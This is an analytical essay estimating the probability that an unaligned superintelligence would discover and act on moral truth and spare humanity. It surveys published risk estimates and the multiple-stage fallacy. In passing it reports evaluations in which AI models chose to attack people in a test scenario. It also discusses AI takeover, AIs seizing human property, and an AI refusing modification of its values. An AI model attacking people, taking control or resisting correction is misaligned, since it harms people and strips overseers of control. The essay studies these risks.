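Benign convergence is about an AI that nobody successfully aligned, but developers trained all of these models to behave well. If Opus 5.5 refuses to attack a stranger, the obvious explanation is that Anthropic trained it to refuse. The refusal is some evidence that alignment can work, but little evidence that an AI would become moral if alignment failed. A better experiment would compare more and less intelligent models that had received no moral training. Even that would be imperfect, because models that learn from human writing absorb human morality from it.

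Lazar asks why models learn to reason well about morality when human writing contains so much bad moral reasoning. If they could separate good arguments from bad ones without help, they might be able to improve on human ethics. But developers also give models explicit moral training after they have learned to predict text. Until someone measures how much each stage contributes, Lazar's puzzle is a weak reason to raise an estimate of access.

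The trend in misconduct as models become more capable is also ambiguous. The attack rate of OpenAI's models rose with each generation, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra, though GPT-6 Astra may not have taken the scenario seriously. Among Anthropic's models, the rate rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and then fell almost to zero. If intelligence alone made AIs moral, a steadier decline would be more likely. But developers also changed their training methods between models, which could have hidden a modest effect of intelligence.

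A superintelligence might not share the failures of present models. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which rewards finishing tasks caused the behavior they saw, though they admit their evidence is indirect. A more intelligent AI might also notice that it was about to do something it would call wrong if asked. But after noticing this conflict between its judgment and its goal, it could either call off the attack or go ahead knowing the attack was wrong.

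## Credences published by people who write on AI risk

People who write on AI risk rarely publish a probability for benign convergence. More often they give one for moral realism or for AI catastrophe as a whole, and readers have to infer what it implies about convergence. All these figures are personal judgments, and two similar ones can be probabilities of different claims.

### Bentham's Bulldog in 2023

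The fullest set of credences comes from Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog. In 2023 he gave moral realism about 85%, the orthogonality thesis about 50%, and the chance that AI would end humanity about 8%. He doubted orthogonality more as a claim about the minds people are likely to build than as a claim about which minds are possible. He agrees that a brilliant AI that only wants paperclips is imaginable. So is a brilliant creationist, and a few exist, but nobody expects a superintelligence to reject evolution. He thinks it would likewise recognize that wanting only paperclips is a mistake.

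The comparison is weaker than it looks. Fossils and genes are evidence against creationism, but if Yetter Chappell is right that many false moralities are coherent, a false morality may not conflict with anything.

Adelstein also had advice for pessimists. Someone who is 99% sure that AI will kill everyone, and who finds his philosophical views plausible, should be only about 50% sure. Let c be the chance of benign convergence in the cases where everyone would otherwise die. Then:

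0.99 × (1 − c) = 0.50, so c is about 0.5

With realism at 0.85, the probabilities of the other three conditions must multiply to about 0.59, or about 0.84 each if they are equal. The pessimist would then have to be 84% confident that an AI nobody aligned would find the moral truth, and equally confident that it would then act on that truth and that the truth would leave people safe. People who find a view plausible are usually much less confident in it than that. A reader who accepted the 85% for realism but gave each of the other conditions 50% would get a c of about 0.11, and should move from 99% to about 88%.

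The advice also omits doubt about content, meaning whether the moral truth favors human survival. A 50% chance that the orthogonality thesis is false because superintelligences would discover the moral truth and follow it covers only realism, access and motivation. Adelstein sets content aside because, like Dung, he doubts that people should resist a morally good extinction, but a pessimist estimating whether people will survive has to include it. If content is given a 75% chance, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of benign convergence falls to 37.5%, and the pessimist should move to about a 62% chance of catastrophe.

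He says he is still worried because the orthogonality thesis might be true, so his own 8% seems to account for the possibility of convergence. If that possibility halves his risk, as it halves the pessimist's, his estimate without it would be about 16%.

### The realist's wager

Adelstein argues for paying less attention to the 15% chance that moral realism is false. If it is false, he says, nothing matters, so it wouldn't be bad if everyone died. People should therefore plan for the case in which realism is true. He gives this "realist's wager" a 50% chance of working. That leaves a 7.5% chance (0.15 × 0.5) that realism is false and the wager fails, and he concludes that there is still a 92.5% chance that moral realism is true.

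That last step is a mistake. The wager is a reason to act as if realism were true, but it doesn't make realism more likely, so the probability stays at 85%. Similarly, miners trapped by a rockfall should tap on the pipes as if someone were listening, because they lose nothing if nobody is, but this doesn't make it more likely that someone is there.

In the other 15% of cases, there is no moral truth for a superintelligence to find, so discovering one can't correct any bad goals it has. The number of people who die doesn't depend on whether their deaths would be bad in some ultimate sense.

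The wager could still affect a decision. Someone who cared only about what happens if moral realism is true could ignore the anti-realist cases and plan around a 59% chance of benign convergence, which is the figure the advice to pessimists implies if realism is true. They might then accept more risk from AI than someone who used the overall figure of 50%. But few people could honestly accept that nothing matters without moral realism, since a mother who stopped believing in it would still pull her son out of the way of a lorry.

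### His later estimates

Adelstein gave a more detailed estimate when he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He listed five ways in which humanity might escape, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed:

| Escape | His probability |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Roughly the present training methods align them | 70% |
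| More sophisticated methods align them | 70% |
| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% |
| The AI can't kill or disempower everyone | 20% |

Multiplying the chances that each escape fails gives 2.6% (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8). He originally gave the last escape a 30% chance of succeeding, which made the total about 2.3%. He lowered that chance to 20% after learning that an ordinary PC could probably run an AI model.

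The 2.6% covers only misaligned AI and counts permanent disempowerment as well as death, so it is not a straightforward revision of the 8% from 2023. He gives roughly another 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways.

Moral convergence isn't among the five escapes. If he still gave it a 50% chance and added it as a sixth, his estimate would fall to 1.3%. The omission is surprising because he once thought convergence could halve the risk, but he doesn't present the list as complete, so it isn't a retraction.

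In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accuses Adelstein of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy, in which someone makes an event look unlikely by dividing it into many stages. People tend to give each stage a middling probability, forget other routes to the same outcome, and adjust too little for the assumption that the earlier stages have happened. Dividing an event into stages can also exaggerate a risk. Someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each year of the next century is committed to a 63% chance of extinction, even if they know nothing about a distant year such as 2093.

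This criticism applies equally to the four conditions for benign convergence. Someone who gives each one 50% because that sounds modest will arrive at 6% without having thought hard about any of them.

Adelstein's more recent work relies less on convergence. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, if the AIs are good at philosophy and willing to change their values in response to arguments. Adelstein guesses that doing this properly would probably lead to an optimal world if moral realism is true. But he first wants strong evidence that the AIs are aligned, because he expects misaligned ones to have alien values and thinks giving them control of the world would be extremely bad.

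This doesn't strictly contradict his earlier view, since even a 50% chance of disaster would be extremely bad. But he now wants developers to give AIs an interest in moral truth, whereas in 2023 he expected AIs to develop one because they were intelligent. According to Forethought, he and the researcher Fin Moorhouse discussed why smart AIs won't necessarily converge on good values on a 2026 podcast.

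Bentham's Bulldog gives only a 60% chance that even AIs designed for the purpose could settle the major moral questions, which is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 advice. If that figure is generously assumed to cover both realism and access, the probabilities of motivation and content would have to multiply to about 0.83, or about 0.91 each, to give a 50% chance of benign convergence.

### Convergence among people with AI advisers

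In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and the philosopher Will MacAskill consider a similar hope about people. They ask whether, in reasonably good conditions where nothing has already made a very good future impossible, most people with power would reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to pursue it. They call this "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". A surprising number of people who read their drafts believed in it so firmly that they thought even a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what was best and doing it.

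Moorhouse and MacAskill think this sort of convergence is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true. If realism is true, people are more likely to end up agreeing, but the truth would probably strike most of them as weird or even alien. As with the duty to give to charity, they might accept it but not act on it, or avoid learning it.

If moral realism is false, there may be nothing to draw people towards the same view. Even if what is right for each person depends on what they would want after ideal reflection, people would still have to decide how to reflect, including how far to trust their intuitions and how much to value simplicity. They could also agree on a theory and disagree about almost everything that follows from it. Two classical utilitarians would both want as much happiness as possible, but they might disagree about which experiences are happiest and what kind of brain or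 computer produces them most efficiently. Each might then think that the other's plan for using whole galaxies would waste nearly all of them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people's broad agreement today does not mean they will agree more later. Nearly everyone values health and wealth because they are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims directly, someone who wants bliss and someone who wants to fulfil their ambitions may have little in common. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could still diverge widely, just as two walkers who start from the same spot will be close together after ten metres but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

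Past moral progress is weak evidence for moral convergence because people today judge history by modern values, so they naturally find that values have improved. Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad logic, but people could ignore them. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and voters might choose AIs in the same way. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, has explored the related problem that people may not recognise themselves in an idealised version of themselves that has finished reflecting. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that many would find that version alien and ignore the advice. Even a willing listener might not understand the argument, just as a Sumerian priest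 in 2500 BC would not have understood an argument about online privacy.

Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. This is little support for the idea that enormous wealth might make people more generous because there may be a limit to how much they want to spend on themselves.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. Early versions of the essay's arguments raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and closer analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. These figures are expected values, not probabilities of convergence. An expected value of 10% could mean a one-in-ten chance of the best possible future and otherwise nothing of value, or a guaranteed future a tenth as good as the best. They also don't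 measure the chance that humanity survives, because they assume it does.

The figure limits how likely convergence can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that their kind of convergence would lead to a "mostly great" future, one with most of the value of the best. If such a future is worth at least half as much as the best one, and other futures have an average value of at least zero, then an expected value of 10% implies at most a 20% chance of a mostly great future, and an expected value of 5% implies at most a 10% chance. These limits cover all routes to such a future combined, including one that Moorhouse and MacAskill consider more promising, in which only some people converge on the truth and then trade with everyone else.

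### What carries over to an AI acting alone

Benign convergence is easier to achieve than a mostly great future. An AI only has to leave people alive and in control of their own lives, and it could do that while being quite wrong about which experiences are happiest, so the many questions that reflection leaves open are less of an obstacle. But leaving people alone might be like keeping them healthy, which many moral views support only until technology offers something better by their standards. A hedonist AI, for example, would have no reason to harm people until it could use their atoms to produce more happiness.

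Some of the obstacles humans face might also disappear. A superintelligence could follow very long moral arguments without an adviser to explain them. But it could have the same reason as a selfish billionaire to ignore them. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people to resist morality because being moral would require them to give up what they already want. An AI with arbitrary goals might have to give up far more.

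Their argument about realism also implies that if the moral truth would seem alien to most people, nobody should be very confident that it would protect them.

Trade, their most promising route, may not be available. A minority of people who care about digital minds could bargain with a majority who don't, because each side has something the other wants. But humans might have nothing to offer an AI that had already taken over, and a lone AI would have no morally better rivals who could bargain with it on humans' behalf.

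Forethought's essay briefly considers AIs with their own values. It distinguishes a world where hardly anyone converges, a world where humans converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs, and a world where a good share of humans, aliens and AIs converge. Many people believe in the second, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it less plausible than the other two, because shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to exactly the same conclusions. They argue that only something about the world itself could do that, such as much stronger arguments for the true morality than for any other, and that this would affect aliens and AIs too.

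Benign convergence requires something like the third world. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't say how likely that world is, but they think people should mostly act as if they live in it, because good actions achieve more there. MacAskill adds that he would probably care more about what happened in such a world. This reasoning is similar to the realist's wager, but without the mistake of treating a reason to act on a possibility as evidence for it.

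### Other views on realism and convergence

MacAskill told the podcast Bold Reasoning with Peter Singer that he has "quite a lot of credence in nihilism", which is usually the view that nothing is right or wrong. If he had to choose a moral theory, he would pick something like classical utilitarianism, but his credence in it is very low. He was not talking about AI, but his doubts about realism, about whether people can find the correct theory, and about its content bear on three of the four conditions.

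The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more sympathetic to convergence. He argues that anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis as a practical matter can't regard education and knowledge as ways of making people morally better. He also finds it odd that a paperclip maximiser would master human moral philosophy in order to deceive people, yet never use it to question its own goal. He accepts that this is possible but denies that it is trivial, a position compatible with a wide range of probabilities. The argument about education isn't decisive, because a pupil who reads about slavery and becomes an abolitionist usually cared about other people beforehand and learned what was happening to them, while an AI without sympathy might learn only how plantations worked from the same book.

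In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi says that if moral facts exist independently of anyone's mind and reason can discover them, future people might come to agree about them, as they probably will about physics. Many optimists have this mechanism in mind. Assadi adds that people might also converge without such facts if ideal reflection led everyone to similar values, though he thinks this is less likely. He gives neither possibility a probability, and he considers them only as ways people might find it easier to cooperate.

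He writes mainly about competition, a danger that convergence alone might not remove. Hunter-gatherers didn't choose to become farmers, and early farmers were less healthy, but farming fed more people, so farming societies won the fights over land. Competition between AIs could similarly favour those that put every resource into growth, and an AI that had learned to respect people might be outcompeted.

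Surveys of effective altruists, who are prominent in work on AI risk, suggest that they are less inclined towards moral realism than philosophers are. In the movement's own surveys, 50.9% of respondents were realists in 2015 and 42.5% in 2017. A later informal poll of about 50 people at a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area found roughly two anti-realists for every realist. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and some respondents didn't at first know what moral realism was, so the poll can't show that realism has declined.

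These polls measure belief in moral realism rather than in benign convergence, but the two are connected. Someone certain that there is no moral truth has to give benign convergence a probability of zero, whatever they think about AI. Some of the community's scepticism about AIs becoming moral may therefore come from its views on moral philosophy. The conference poll also counts against the premise of the realist's wager. Anti-realists typically answered a follow-up question with something like "I have a preference for it", so people evidently don't need moral realism to care what happens.

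### Do estimates of AI catastrophe already include convergence?

A probability of AI catastrophe, often called p(doom), should account for everything that might prevent one, including an AI's moral insight, but it is often hard to tell what someone has included. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* warns that people use different definitions and often don't say what period they have in mind. Some mean human extinction, while others include any permanent loss of control. Some assume governments will do nothing, while others allow for bans and treaties.

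Someone who is 99% sure that a superintelligence would kill everyone can give benign convergence at most a 1% chance, because that 1% has to cover every way people might survive. Adelstein is therefore advising such a person to reject a judgment they have already made, at least implicitly, and not just to add something they forgot.

It helps to know whether a lower estimate is for takeover or for death. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most humans would die because of one. He evidently thought an AI that took over might well leave most people alive. It could do so because it had discovered the moral truth, because it had picked up a little concern for people in training, or because it had something to gain from sparing them.

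In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Assadi argues that AIs might respect human property even if they had no use for human workers, because seizing it could disrupt the capital markets that the AIs relied on. Someone persuaded by this could have a low p(doom) even if they thought moral convergence was unlikely.

Takeover estimates can also include outcomes that aren't catastrophes. In April 2026, MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that a misaligned AI that took over could have goals that people consider better or worse. He thinks the character that developers try to give AIs now could affect which goals it would have. This would depend on training partly succeeding, and wouldn't require the AI to discover anything about ethics.

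Other people do seem to count on moral truth. David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, used to concentrate on mathematical proofs that AI systems are safe. By July 2026, when he appeared on The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), his p(doom) had fallen to 5%. He now hopes that aligned AIs will recognise a shared notion of the good and defend it together. This is close to benign convergence, but the AIs in his coalition are already aligned, so the 5% isn't evidence that unaligned AIs would become moral.

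The economist Scott Sumner has suggested that more intelligent agents are more ethical. Bayesian Investor writes in *Further Thoughts on AI Ethics* (2025) that Sumner's position resembles the moral realism that has made many people complacent about AI takeover. If that is right, some people's estimates of takeover risk are already low partly because they expect moral convergence.

The table lists the main estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe and how moral convergence seems to factor into each. Toby Ord's estimate, from his book *The Precipice*, is for the next hundred years. Carlsmith's was about 5% in 2021, and he raised it in 2022.

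| Person | Year | Probability of what | Estimate | Role of convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century | about 10% | implicit at most |
| Carlsmith | 2022 | existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | over 10% | implicit at most |
| Bentham's Bulldog | 2023 | AI ends humanity | about 8% | apparently included |
| Christiano | 2023 | most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% | one of several reasons an AI might spare people |
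| MacAskill | 2025 | AI takeover | roughly 1–40% | little, since a moral AI could also take over |
| Bentham's Bulldog | after the 2025 book | misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | 2.6% | not among the five escapes |
| Dalrymple | 2026 | "doom" | 5% | apparently included, among aligned AIs |

These estimates probably also underrepresent people who expect AIs to become moral without help, since such people have little reason to make a career of writing about AI risk.

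A reader who adjusts one of these estimates for moral convergence may count it twice. Suppose Maria puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10%, having already allowed for a 20% chance that moral convergence would prevent it. Without that allowance, her estimate would be 12.5%. A reader who reduces her 10% by another 20% gets 8%, which is too low by her own assumptions. To avoid this, the reader would have to ask Maria how likely catastrophe would be if no AI ever became moral by itself.

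## What the combined probability comes to

Nobody can measure the probability of any of the four conditions, so multiplying the estimates can only show what a person's own judgments imply. This is still useful because people can easily call benign convergence quite likely without noticing how confident they would have to be about all four conditions at once. Catastrophe here means harm to humans, even if that harm would be right according to the true morality.

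### A sceptic, a middle position and an optimist

The twelve input probabilities below are all judgments. Each column gives one imaginary person's probability for each condition, assuming the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Sceptic | Middle | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | 35% | 50% | 80% |
| Access | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Motivation | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| Content | 50% | 70% | 85% |
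| **Benign convergence** | **0.2%** | **2.8%** | **33%** |

Survey evidence supports only the figures for realism. The middle person starts at 50% because about half of the philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey clearly chose a view on which moral truth doesn't depend on attitudes.

The access figures use the earlier illustration, in which a superintelligence has a 90% chance of finding the truth if good reasoning alone is enough and a 20% chance if it isn't. The sceptic puts the probability that good reasoning alone is enough at zero, the middle person at about 29%, and the optimist at about 86%.

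On motivation, the sceptic expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has, but allows a 5% chance of being wrong. The middle person also allows that training might accidentally give an AI a sincere wish to do right. The optimist thinks a mind able to understand why cruelty is wrong would usually stop being cruel.

Optimists about the content of moral truth point out that most moral theories forbid killing everyone. Sceptics reply that people find those theories plausible because of how humans evolved, so their plausibility is poor evidence about a truth that doesn't depend on human minds.

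Even the optimist, who gives no condition less than 60%, ends up at only one in three. To see which condition matters most, start with the middle person's figures and replace one at a time:

| Condition replaced | Result with the sceptic's figure | Result with the optimist's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Access | 1.4% | 5.6% |
| Motivation | 0.7% | 8.4% |
| Content | 2.0% | 3.4% |

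The estimate for motivation affects the result most, because the probabilities are multiplied and the sceptic and the optimist differ by the largest ratio on motivation. The optimist's figure is twelve times the sceptic's, compared with four times for access and a little over twice for realism. The gap in percentage points is slightly larger for access (60, against 55 for motivation), but this matters less in a product than the ratio. Someone trying to improve the middle estimate would therefore do better to work on motivation than on realism, unless they are nearly certain that realism is false, which alone keeps the result close to zero.

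### An estimate for each theory of morality

The middle person's 40% for access is an average over very different kinds of moral truth. The essay *Moral realism and AI alignment* distinguishes versions of realism by what they imply about AI. One could similarly give each theory of morality its own figures for access, motivation and content.

The starting weights come from the 2020 survey's question about the nature of morality, though treating them as probabilities is a judgment. The shares for the five named theories add up to 94.9%, so dividing each by 0.949 gives about 28% for non-naturalism, 33% for naturalist realism, 22% for constructivism, 11% for expressivism and 6% for error theory.

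Constructivism needs two rows, because Street's version makes morality depend on each agent's own values, while the Kantian version makes it the same for every agent.

A view like Street's could still lead everyone to the same values if there were one objectively correct way to improve a person's values. But Forethought points out that people usually hold such views because they doubt that anything about morality is objectively correct, and that it is unclear why someone who preferred a different way of reflecting should give it up. Kantians think they can answer this, because nobody can choose to stop being an agent.

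The survey question didn't separate the two versions, so the even split in the table is a guess. The figures for access, motivation and content are also judgments. The last column is the product of the other figures in each row.

| Theory | Weight | Access | Motivation | Content | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-naturalism | 28% | 30% | 15% | 60% | 0.8% |
| Naturalist realism | 33% | 50% | 15% | 70% | 1.7% |
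| Kantian constructivism | 11% | 50% | 60% | 90% | 3.0% |
| Street's constructivism | 11% | 90% | 90% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Expressivism | 11% | none | none | none | 0% |
| Error theory | 6% | none | none | none | 0% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | | **5.9%** |

The probability of access is lowest for non-naturalism, because an AI could discover its moral facts only by thought. On both realist views, an AI could know what is right and not care, so the probability of motivation is only 15%.

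An AI is more likely to be motivated to follow moral truth if Kantian constructivism is correct, because ignoring morality would be irrational by the standards of its own agency. In Street's version of constructivism, the AI easily finds and follows the moral truth, but only because that truth consists of its own values, which are unlikely to protect people.

Expressivism and error theory add nothing to the combined probability, because on either view there is no moral truth for an AI to find. If error theory is true, an AI that worked this out might even drop any scruples it already had.

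The total of 5.9% is about twice the middle person's 2.8%, mainly because it includes constructivism. The two realist theories alone come to 2.5%. Kantian constructivism accounts for half of the total with only 11% of the weight. The middle person left it out because it isn't strictly realism, but a morality that binds every agent could protect people just as well as one independent of all agents.

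The total also differs from the product of the table's averages. The four theories that allow for moral truth have a combined weight of 83%, and their averages are 48.6% for access, 30.9% for motivation and 60.7% for content. Multiplying these four numbers gives 7.6%, which is too high because nearly two-fifths of the average motivation comes from Street's constructivism, where the content is almost never safe.

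The 5.9% is sensitive to several of the judgments:

- If an AI that accepted the Kantian argument had a 20% chance of acting on it, and not 60%, the total would fall to 3.9%.
- If expressivism and error theory had half the weight between them, it would fall to 3.6%.
- If motivation were 40% for both realist theories, it would rise to about 10%.

### How much the risk would change

Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 20% chance if no AI ever discovers and follows the moral truth, and benign convergence has a 6% chance. The possibility of convergence then lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points (0.20 × 0.06), from 20% to 18.8%. The reduction would be about 6.5 points with the optimist's 33% and less than 0.05 points with the sceptic's 0.2%.

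The reduction of 1.2 points is a maximum because it assumes that all of the danger comes from AIs intelligent enough to discover moral truth, which is unlikely. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out the premises of Joe Carlsmith's argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity. The argument requires only systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering and persuasion. A system could excel at all of these and still be poor at moral philosophy.

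If half of the danger comes from systems like that, the reduction is at most 0.6 percentage points. If a third of those systems would discover the moral truth only after seizing control, the reduction is 0.4 points (0.20 × 0.5 × 2/3 × 0.06).

These figures also leave out the harm that convergence could do. Häggström points out that an AI with humane goals might abandon them if it learned that morality required something else. The table of theories gives a rough idea of how likely this is. The chance that an AI discovers a moral truth, obeys it and thereby endangers people is about 0.5% from non-naturalism, 0.7% from naturalist realism and 0.3% from Kantian constructivism, or 1.6% in all. (Street's constructivism adds nothing here, because an aligned AI's own values would be friendly to people.)

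A 1.6% chance is much smaller than 6%, but it applies to the 80% of cases that would otherwise have ended well. If half of those cases include a superintelligence able to discover moral truth, harmful convergence adds about 0.6 points to the risk (0.80 × 0.5 × 0.016), which cancels the 0.6-point reduction.

An aligned AI might be less willing than an unaligned one to act on such a truth, because it would care about people directly or because its makers had taught it to defer to them. If this halved the chance that it would act, harmful convergence would add only 0.3 points, and moral discovery would still make people slightly safer on balance. But it isn't obvious that moral discovery would make people safer. Someone who thinks the moral truth is probably alien to human concerns should expect its discovery to make people less safe, especially if they also think alignment will probably succeed.

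### The multiple-stage fallacy

A result as low as 6% could come from the multiple-stage fallacy, the error that Harms sees in Adelstein's estimate of AI risk. Yudkowsky illustrates the fallacy with an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave him about a 50% chance at each. Trump had passed four of them by the following March. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the chance on prediction markets was about 75%.

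People who commit the fallacy usually make three errors: they adjust too little for the success of earlier stages, overlook other routes to the outcome, and prefer middling probabilities. To match the markets, Silver would have had to assign something like 90% and 80% to Trump's last two stages, which would have sounded overconfident in advance.

The encyclopedia-style entry *Multiple stage fallacy* is more cautious and calls the fallacy "purported". It allows that a low estimate may have been reasonable in August 2015. Silver's more likely mistake was giving Trump the same 50% chance at the last stage as at the first, since a candidate who had already won several early contests was probably stronger than Silver had assumed.

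Yudkowsky also criticized the programmer Jeff Kaufman, who had used many stages to estimate whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that someone will later revive them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman described the fallacy as a way to get predictions wrong but denied that he had committed it. He said each of his probabilities already assumed that the earlier stages had gone well, and he had left out alternative routes because one route was far more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more examples of people using the method before anyone called it a fallacy.

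Readers of the exchange were divided too. One complained that the name confuses the claim that dividing an event into stages is a mistake with the claim that people often make mistakes when they do it. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time. But another reader thought Kaufman had probably adjusted too little. His figures gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, it would probably be because cryonics had become popular and successful, which would also make it more likely that someone would learn how to revive people.

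*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* attacks Adelstein's five-stage estimate of AI risk. Adelstein defends the estimate by contrasting his stages with Silver's stages for Trump. If Trump passed the first three, he was very likely to pass the rest, because they all depended on his popularity. Adelstein sees no similar connection between his own stages. He adds that people can also go wrong by failing to multiply probabilities when a claim needs many things to be true. Carlsmith similarly argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that extra premises tend to push an estimate down, but using very few can hide how many conditions the conclusion depends on.

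The best response is to check the estimate of benign convergence for each of the errors Yudkowsky describes. Assigning middling probabilities to every condition is a real problem, but a limited one when there are only four conditions. If each of the middle person's inputs should be a fifth higher, the result roughly doubles, from 2.8% to 5.8%. With six conditions, the same error would make the result about a third of what it should be.

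Another way to catch this error is to merge two conditions and estimate directly how likely an unaligned superintelligence is to discover and obey a moral truth, if there is one. The middle person's figures imply 8% (0.4 × 0.2). If that person would directly estimate 25%, at least one of these judgments needs to change. Using 25% would raise the estimate of benign convergence to about 9%.

Correcting for a failure to learn from earlier stages could lower the estimate here. Trump's early victories made his later ones more likely, but an AI's success at the first three conditions can make the fourth less likely. If we found out that an AI nobody had aligned knew the moral truth and was obeying it, the figures in the table of theories would give a 56% chance that Street's constructivism was right and the AI was only obeying its own values. Given that discovery, the chance that people were safe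 would be 37%, below the average of 61% for content.

### Routes that do not need realism

The remaining error is to overlook other ways to reach the same outcome. Carlsmith calls his estimates lower bounds, because AI could cause a catastrophe in ways that don't satisfy all of his premises. Similarly, an unaligned AI might spare people even if some of the four conditions were false.

The post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns of the opposite error of making an event look likely by listing many routes to it. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a combined probability of about 40%, even if nobody has a good reason to give any of them as much as 5%. A route should therefore count only if it is a real alternative and no other part of the calculation already includes it.

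One possible route is that AIs might develop moral norms for the same reason humans did, because groups need them to cooperate. If those norms led an unaligned superintelligence to leave people safe, that would be benign convergence, even though the AI had not discovered any independent moral truth. The estimate should include this route by adding its probability separately to the four-condition product.

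The addition should be small, because norms of cooperation mainly protect those who take part. Pirate crews had strict rules for sharing loot among themselves but robbed everyone else. A society of AIs could likewise keep its promises to other AIs and still take people's land. If this route has a 2% chance of protecting people when the others fail, which is again a judgment, the total rises from 5.9% to about 7.8%.

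Economic competition could also favour some values over others, but this gives little reason to expect AIs to become kinder. Forethought considers the idea that altruists might eventually control most wealth, because people who care about future generations save more and spend less on themselves. But any patient agent would benefit from saving in the same way, and a paperclip maximiser could be as patient as an altruist.

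More promisingly, an AI trained on human writing might absorb some concern for people. Sekatskaya asks whether a superintelligence would keep that concern once it could rewrite itself. She imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people from caring about babies. Most people would refuse it, even for a reward, because they care about babies. She thinks an AI could refuse its own version of the pill if concern for people was part of its character, and if people gave it legal rights and stopped modifying it without its consent. She expects that an AI that experienced its values as imposed by threats would delete them as soon as it could.

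Bostrom's argument about goal preservation supports part of this, since an AI that cared about people would have a reason to keep caring. But an AI that cared a little about people and much more about something else might accept the pill if it gained enough. Sekatskaya's claim about rights is more speculative. An AI with good values might welcome modifications that corrected its mistakes, and legal protection would make an AI with bad values harder to stop.

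Values absorbed from human text do not belong in an estimate of benign convergence, because counting them there would lower the estimated risk twice for the same reason. An AI that cares enough about people to leave them safe counts as aligned here, even if its makers succeeded partly by luck, and most estimates of whether alignment will succeed already include this possibility. Adelstein, for example, is optimistic about present training methods partly because he thinks training an AI on text and rewarding what people like naturally produces something people like.

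Some cases are harder to classify, such as an AI that training leaves with a confused mixture of human values, which it then sorts out by thinking about ethics. If it protects people because it has discovered a truth that any agent could discover, the four conditions cover it, and human writing has only helped it access that truth. If it has only made its inherited values more consistent, and an AI with different inherited values would have reached different conclusions, its good behaviour belongs in the estimate of alignment.
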